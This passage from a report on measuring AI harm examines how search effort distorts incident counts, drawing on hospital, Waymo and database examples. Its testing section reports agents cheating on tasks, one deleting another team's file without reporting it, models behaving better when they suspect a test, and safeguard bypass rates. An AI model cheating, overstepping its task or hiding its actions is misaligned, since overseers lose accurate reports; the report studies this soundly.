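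Piao and colleagues found eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, that don't treat AI problems as part of their formal disclosure programmes but let people report them by email, online form or similar means. These channels make it easier for the company to learn of a problem. They may also make the public less likely to learn of it, if someone who would have gone to a journalist writes to the company instead.

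The Tumbler Ridge case also shows that finding a danger doesn't always lead to reporting it. Twelve OpenAI employees reportedly flagged the user's conversations as a sign of imminent risk and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack but allegedly rejected the recommendation. It said at the time that the account had not met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan.

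Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe the same problem in older industries. They list organisational cultures of "no bad news" and active concealment of risk among the conditions that precede disasters, and say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8. In the case of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed several hospital patients in the 1980s, overconfidence in the design was enough to make operators and regulators discount the incidents. These examples make it unsafe to assume that AI developers never hide incidents, though they don't show that any do.

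Legal risk can make companies either more or less willing to report incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes one commentator who thinks that incident reporting could expose companies to lawsuits. A representative of the Future Society, a policy organisation, argues that a well-designed reporting system would protect them, because a company that took part and acted on what it learned could show a court that it had behaved reasonably. If companies' lawyers share the first view, closer monitoring may well come with more secrecy.

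The premise is therefore most likely to hold for practices that include a firm commitment to publish, and for harms that outsiders would notice anyway. It is least likely to hold for internal monitoring whose results the company can keep private.

### What a ranking by count rewards

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* already lets people see which developers are associated with the most incidents, broken down by severity. In *How is AI harming us?*, the Initiative warns that the underlying data, 1,600 AIID incidents, come from voluntary reports and so have some sampling bias. It also warns that any patterns need further analysis, but people can easily repeat the ranking without these warnings.

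Suppose a company ranked third by incident count is deciding whether to search its old logs for harmful behaviour. If it finds four incidents and publishes them, it may fall to last place, even though its customers would be better off because it could then repair whatever caused the incidents. If it doesn't search, it stays third. The ranking therefore discourages the search, and would also make it harder for employees who favour publication to persuade their managers.

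Companies can withdraw from voluntary disclosure whenever they like. Fourteen companies submitted reports to the Transparency Index in 2024 and seven in 2025, and in 2026 xAI failed for the first time to return the Safety Index's survey. There is no evidence that incident rankings caused either change, but companies that lost customers because of such a ranking could also stop disclosing.

A good argument on the other side is that bad publicity can make companies safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that US mines had fewer injuries once operators had to include their safety records in reports to investors, and that AI providers reduced gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. The law required disclosure in the first case and outsiders made the measurements in the second, so neither the mines nor the AI providers could easily improve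 their standing by looking less hard for problems, as a developer can with AI incidents that only it can see.

Giving credit for disclosure reduces the penalty, and both indexes already do this to some extent. But the more an index rewards companies for reporting, the less suitable it is for researchers testing whether good practices reduce incidents.

### Would ignoring the counts excuse real failures?

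A critic could reply that if developers can always attribute a high count to careful searching, none can ever be found at fault, and the worst developers will be the first to use this excuse. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, a 2026 study that maps AIID incidents to legal provisions, describes incident reports as an "imperfect but valuable empirical window" into whether a company's governance leaves any trace when its systems fail.

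The critic is right about very large differences, because the bounding calculation can also show that detection bias is an unlikely explanation. If one company has 20 times as many incidents per user as another, and chance can't account for the difference, detection bias alone can explain it only if the first company's incidents are at least 20 times as likely to come to light. That is conceivable for unfair decisions that nobody sees, but hardly for images posted on a social network. Outside researchers estimated the number of images that Grok produced, so xAI can't attribute the figure to its own diligence in looking for them.

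A single incident can show that a safety practice failed. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker from ChatGPT, but the attacker opened a second account that OpenAI failed to detect. In January 2026, xAI announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Investigators then found that the separate Grok app would still make such images and that people could share them on X.

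## Which measurements separate real harm from the effort spent finding it?

Public counts of AI incidents rarely come with a record of how hard people looked for incidents. Hospital records track search effort better, because hospitals bill for each scan. Researchers have used these bills to measure how searching changes a safety statistic.

### Blood clots after surgery

Blood clots can form in the deep veins of a patient's legs after an operation, and a piece that breaks off and travels to the lungs can kill the patient. Many leg clots cause no symptoms, so doctors find them only by scanning. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study in which a hospital scanned injured patients every week. Doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots that the scans revealed, so scanning only when a doctor suspected a clot would have found about one in seven of them.

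The US government publishes hospitals' clot rates as a measure of quality. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) examined whether the rates reflect quality or how often hospitals scan for clots. They used data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, on 954,926 discharges from 2,786 hospitals after 11 kinds of major operation. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned.

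| | Quarter of hospitals that scanned least | Quarter that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Recorded clots per 1,000 patients, adjusted for patients' risks | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The hospitals that scanned most did five times as many scans as those that scanned least and recorded 2.7 times as many clots. The low-scanning hospitals recorded about one clot for every six scans, while the extra scans at the high-scanning hospitals added about one for every 16. These diminishing returns match the search curve's prediction.

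Hospitals with the most accreditations and other signs of quality also recorded more clots than those with the fewest (6.4 per 1,000 patients against 4.8), even though they gave recommended preventive treatment slightly more often (95.5% against 93.3%).

Doctors order scans when they suspect clots, so some hospitals may scan more because their patients have more clots. Bilimoria and colleagues adjusted for patients' risks, but they had to rely on administrative records. *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (2014) notes that others questioned the results for this reason.

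Comparing a hospital with itself avoids some of this difficulty. Malhotra, Goldberg and colleagues (2014), in *DVT Surveillance Program in the ICU*, studied an intensive care unit that began to scan the legs of all its injured patients twice a week. The unit recorded 18 leg clots in the 36 months before the change and 78 in the 48 months after it. Lung clots fell from 22 to 21, even though the second period was a year longer. The unit may have treated more patients in the second period, which would explain part of the rise in leg clots but would also mean that lung clots per patient fell even further. Judged by its leg clots, the unit's care would have seemed to be getting worse, when patients were probably getting safer.

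The quality measure is still in use. The current specification from AHRQ, the US health research agency, is *PSI 12 Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate* (2025). It excludes patients who already had a clot in one of the larger leg veins when they arrived, but it doesn't adjust for how often a hospital scans. The exclusion gives hospitals a reason to scan early, because they can improve their score by documenting clots that patients had on arrival. Scanning patients after surgery will find more clots and make the score worse. In *The role of early venous duplex screening in improving patient safety indicator-12*, Surti, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked at 196 patients whose clots the measure had attributed to the hospital and who had had a scan within 48 hours of admission. About a fifth already had a clot at that scan.

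### Dividing by use

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, is the best example of a company that publishes how much its product is used. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
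| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's crashes are more likely to be recorded than human drivers' crashes, which could bias this comparison. A federal order requires Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, while the human figures come from police reports. According to the US road safety regulator, people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for the missing crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The airbag comparison also shows an 82% advantage without any correction, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

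Dividing by miles also assumes that the miles are equally dangerous. The human injury rate is 6.71 per million miles on Waymo's routes in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are yearly averages.

Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's figures count its own cars that crash, so comparing them with human crashes instead of crashed human-driven cars would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high relative to human drivers' as it is.

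The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has made its own comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries per mile. If the researchers had counted every report, Waymo's cars would have appeared to crash more often than people do.

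Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo's competitors don't publish their driverless miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

Some critics dispute which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. Miller (2026) quotes an Impact NYC report that found Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Miller rejects the finding. Waymo says no public data allow a verifiable comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Professional drivers may well be safer than average, so the 82% figure wouldn't necessarily apply to them.

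Another criticism is that Waymo does most of the analysis itself. An observer quoted in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* agreed that outside analyses would be more credible, but pointed out that the data were available and nobody else had done the work. The IIHS study partly addresses this, though it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures.

### An incident index and a usage index

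No chatbot developer publishes usage data as complete as Waymo's mileage. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) therefore relied on public data, dividing an index of incidents by an index of usage. The incident index combines four series: AIID entries, lawsuits over frontier AI, OpenAI's content moderation figures, and Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines five others, including the number of ChatGPT users and the amount businesses spend on access to models.

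By 2025 the ratio had fallen to 19.6% of its 2023 level. Leaving out any one series gave a figure between 11.2% and 30.9%, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 tests that left out one or two series. The exception left out both AIID and the lawsuits, so only company figures remained on the incident side, and those are incomplete for 2023.

These checks show that the fall doesn't depend on one unusual series, but they don't establish that AI became five times safer per use, because the share of harm that becomes public may also have fallen. AIID entries roughly doubled over the period, while business spending on models grew 25-fold. AIID's editors could hardly have processed 25 times as many incidents, so the ratio of entries to spending would have fallen steeply even if AI systems had not improved. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting in AIID far outweighs the effect of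 greater public attention.

The company figures have a different bias, because a developer that invests in detection will ban more accounts, and many of those bans prevent harm instead of recording it. Trout and colleagues could compare incidents with usage inside a single company only for OpenAI, from 2024 to 2025. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about an eighth. Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection may have hidden a larger improvement.

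Trout and colleagues' usage measures are also rough. Models that reason at length process far more text for the same task, and Google's figures include the AI it runs on every search. They say that their incident index has weak validity and that the fall indicates a direction but doesn't prove a trend, because they have only three yearly figures.

A better denominator would be the number of occasions on which a particular harm could occur. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, tried to count conversations in which people sought emotional support. Developers could count these in their own records, but outsiders have to estimate the number.

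### Outcomes that are hard to miss

Analysts can avoid much of the detection problem by counting only outcomes that people almost always notice. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for their period. They assumed that none had gone unreported, because the press would have covered a death, but they could not have assumed the same about minor damage such as scraped bumpers.

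The drawback of counting severe outcomes is that they are rare. Waymo's rates imply about 182 injury crashes over its 271 million miles, but only about three with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With so few serious crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. That range is still high enough to conclude that serious crashes fell, but a safety practice that prevented a fifth of them would be much harder to detect.

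For deaths, the numbers are smaller still. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering who studies self-driving cars, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that nobody has enough data yet to know anything about fatalities. A rough calculation supports this. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and 36,640 people died on the roads in the latest year, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three people would die over the distance Waymo has driven. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction, researchers would need more than six billion miles, over 20 times Waymo's total. These figures are approximate because the national rate includes rural roads and motorways.

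Exploited vulnerabilities are a similar outcome in software. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Google tracked 90 zero-days (flaws that attackers used before a patch existed) in 2025. That total covers all software, so most products will have had none or one, which is too few to compare them. Investigators also see different samples of attacks. The paper reports that attackers got in through vulnerabilities in 20% of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 report, but in 33% of the cases in which the security firm Mandiant could identify the route.

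This method works for few AI harms, because people have to notice AI's part in the harm as well as the harm itself. They usually notice both after a driverless car crash, but often miss the AI's part after a suicide linked to a chatbot. Ranking developers by obvious harms would also leave out any reduction in hidden ones, such as unfair rejections of job applicants.

### Testing every system in the same way

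An outside tester can search every system equally hard instead of waiting for incidents. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran the test on 20 models, using the same 25 scenarios for each, and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. Average cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

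The number of cheats a tester finds depends on how often the model cheats, how many runs the tester makes, and how likely the tester is to spot a cheat. Gray Swan makes the same number of runs for every model. If it is also equally likely to spot each model's cheats, the difference in results reflects how often the models cheat. A developer can't improve its result by searching less, because Gray Swan does the searching. Gray Swan also keeps the scenarios private, so a developer can't easily train its models on them.

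Gray Swan measures effort even more explicitly in its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, where it reports the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards in one attempt. In the chemical test, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A list of successful attacks isn't enough to calculate this rate, because it leaves out the failed attempts.

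Running each model the same number of times doesn't guarantee an equal chance of detecting cheating, because a more capable model may cheat in ways that are harder to spot. Testers must also decide to look for cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. It warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited the test. A laboratory that recorded only the final scores would have counted these cheats as successes.

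Another limitation is that models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Two models might both cheat in 20% of runs when they believe a task is real, but in only 2% when they suspect a test. If one suspects a test in 10% of runs and the other in 90%, their measured cheating rates will be 18.2% and 3.8%, even though both would cheat equally often in real use. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, as it apparently did for the experimental Claude model that kept attacking until it decided its target was real.

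Chance may also explain the order of the best few models. If each scenario had just one variant, a rate of 0.8% would be a single cheat in 125 runs. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

This method needs the least cooperation from developers, since anyone with access to the models can use it. But Gray Swan measures behaviour in 25 chosen scenarios, not harm to real people, and a different set of scenarios might rank the models differently. Software researchers could run a similar comparison by having the same AI system search two browsers for flaws, with the same number of runs on each. A fair comparison would need several search methods, because Elder and colleagues found that different methods uncover different flaws.

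### Publishing the search along with the findings

Where people do search unequally, they could at least say how much they searched. Pesoli and colleagues set out an accounting scheme for AI systems that look for vulnerabilities. It records the number of runs, the number of suspected flaws they produce, the share that turn out to be real, and the cost of checking them. From these it gives

cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of searching + cost of checking) ÷ (suspected flaws × share confirmed)

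This measure was designed to show where effort is spent, but it can also help show whether a product is running out of flaws. Suppose a company pays $20,000 for 1,000 runs and another $20,000 to check the 200 suspected flaws they produce. It confirms 20, at a total cost of $2,000 per confirmed flaw. After fixing them, it repeats the search a year later with the same model, instructions and budget. It again gets 200 suspected flaws but confirms only five, at $8,000 each. The rising cost is good evidence that the flaws this method can find are becoming scarce. If the company had published only the counts of 20 and 5, readers could not have ruled out that it had searched less.

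The example works because the company repeated exactly the same search. If it had switched to a better model in the second year, it might have found 20 flaws again at $2,000 each, and nobody could have known how many of the old kind remained. A company that changes its method should therefore also run the old one for comparison. Time alone is a poor measure of effort. Pesoli and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, but two weeks could include ten runs or 100,000.

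Readers also need records of effort to interpret a search that finds nothing. Anthropic's first review of its old tests found about one break-in for every 47,000 runs. If a rival's models broke in at the same rate but the rival reviewed only 10,000 runs, it would have about a four in five chance of finding none. If it then announced "no incidents" without giving the number of runs, its models would look safer than Anthropic's, and readers couldn't see that the search was too small to show whether they were.

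Ozment doubted that anyone would ever measure the effort of vulnerability hunters, but AI systems make this easier because they can log every run automatically. Companies would still need to publish the logs, or at least the totals, and few have a reason to. Sidhu and colleagues propose a common template for reporting AI incidents, which would be a convenient place to record how an incident came to light and how many records the company had searched.

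### Estimating the missing incidents from overlap

If two databases cover the same kind of event, researchers can use their overlap to estimate how many events both missed. The method is called capture-recapture, after the way ecologists estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that one database lists 60 incidents, another lists 50, and 20 incidents are in both. The second database contains 20 of the first one's 60 incidents, or one third. If it catches a third of all incidents, its 50 entries imply a total of 150:

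estimated total = 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

Together the databases list 90 different incidents, so about 60 of the estimated 150 are missing from both. Because the overlap is so small, the total could be anywhere from about 110 to 190 from sampling error alone.

The method assumes that an incident's presence in one database does not change its chance of being in the other. AI incident databases break this assumption because they draw on the same news coverage. Suppose 1,500 incidents happened and the press covered 150 of them. If the first database picks up 40% of the covered incidents and the second picks up a third, independently of each other, they will have 60 and 50 entries with 20 in common. The estimate will again be 150, which is the number of incidents the press covered but only a tenth of the true total.

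Even the estimate of press-covered incidents will be too low if some are more newsworthy than others. For example, 50 of the 150 covered incidents might be famous and 100 obscure. If the first database catches 80% of the famous ones and 20% of the obscure ones, and the second catches 70% and 15%, they still have 60 and 50 entries. But they now share about 31, because both contain most of the famous incidents, and the estimate falls to about 97. Copying between databases also makes the estimate too low, and AIID has taken some of its incidents from AIAAIC.

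Other errors make the estimate too high. If researchers fail to recognise five of the 20 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the estimate rises from 150 to 200. It also rises if the two searches tend to find different things. In Elder and colleagues' study, source code scanners found 823 vulnerabilities and the other three techniques together found 211, with only one in common. The formula would give a total of about 174,000, far too many for a single program.

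Researchers could apply the method to merged data such as those of Allmendinger and colleagues, but the result would be only a rough minimum for the number of incidents, and only if they had matched the records carefully. Lists from two different sources would be better, such as newspaper reports and insurance claims, or complaints to a regulator and a developer's own logs. Such lists exist for some harms, but most are private.

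### Before and after a reporting rule

When a law requires companies to report incidents from a certain date, the probability that an incident is reported changes suddenly, while the number of harmful events should change little from one month to the next. A jump in the count on that date therefore measures the change in reporting.

Suppose companies covered by a new law go from 10 reported incidents a month to 25, while similar companies outside the law go from 10 to 12. The second group shows how much the count would have grown anyway, perhaps because of wider use. The law therefore multiplied reporting by 2.5 ÷ 1.2, or about 2.1. Since companies can't report more than all their incidents, they must have reported less than half of them before the law.

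This assumes that nothing else changed for the covered companies at the same time. That could be wrong if companies fixed their products just before the law began, or stopped looking for incidents they would have had to report.

Until June 2025, the federal order on automated vehicles required companies to report any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The revised order set thresholds closer to those for police reports. Only 22% of crashes in Teoh and colleagues' sample were serious enough for a police report, so the number of reports could have fallen by more than half with no change in how the cars drove. An analyst can check whether a fall came from the new thresholds or from safer driving by looking at injury crashes, which companies had to report under both versions.

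The new AI laws are less suitable because few incidents meet their thresholds and companies report them to regulators rather than to public databases. Regulators could help by publishing monthly totals for each type of harm.

### Outcomes that a practice can't affect

The bug bounty test described earlier compares data leaks with false answers. The general method is to compare the harm that a practice is meant to prevent with a harm it can't affect, which epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. People should notice and report both harms in much the same way.

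Suppose a developer improves how its chatbot responds to users who talk about suicide. The next year, reported incidents of self-harm fall from 20 to 15, while reported incidents in which the chatbot invents court cases rise from 20 to 30. The new safeguard does not affect invented court cases, so the 50% rise in those reports suggests that the chatbot has become more widely used or more closely watched. Without the safeguard, one would have expected self-harm reports to rise by 50% too, to 30. The estimated reduction is therefore 50%, compared with 25% in the raw counts.

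The calculation assumes that use and attention grew equally for both harms. It fails if the developer started to monitor conversations about suicide, because this would reveal more self-harm incidents but not more invented court cases. The counts are also so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 80% to an increase of about 20%.

The IIHS data allow an imperfect version of this test. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. A car has much less influence over whether another vehicle hits it from behind. If differences in reporting and road conditions explained the whole 40%, Waymo's cars would still rear-end other vehicles about 85% less often (0.09 ÷ 0.60 = 0.15). The true reduction is probably larger, because a car that brakes smoothly also helps prevent others from hitting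 it.

### What each method needs

Analysts can combine several of these methods, and can put bounds on whatever detection bias remains.

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Usage denominator | Each mile or conversation is equally risky, and incidents are equally likely to come to light | Usage figures for each system, in a unit that fits the harm |
| Outcomes that are hard to miss | Nearly every case is noticed and linked to the system | Enough severe cases to rule out chance |
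| Equal-effort testing | Models behave in tests as they do in real use, and testers spot each model's failures equally well | Access to every system and private test scenarios |
| Recording effort | A run or an hour of searching means the same in each search compared | Runs, methods, suspected findings and the share confirmed, including searches that found nothing |
| Overlap between databases | Being in one database doesn't change an incident's chance of being in the other | Two lists from different sources, with carefully matched records |
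| Before and after a reporting rule | Nothing else changed for the covered companies on that date | Dated reports from companies inside and outside the rule |
| Comparison outcome | Use, attention and reporting changed equally for both harms | Dated counts of both harms for the same system |
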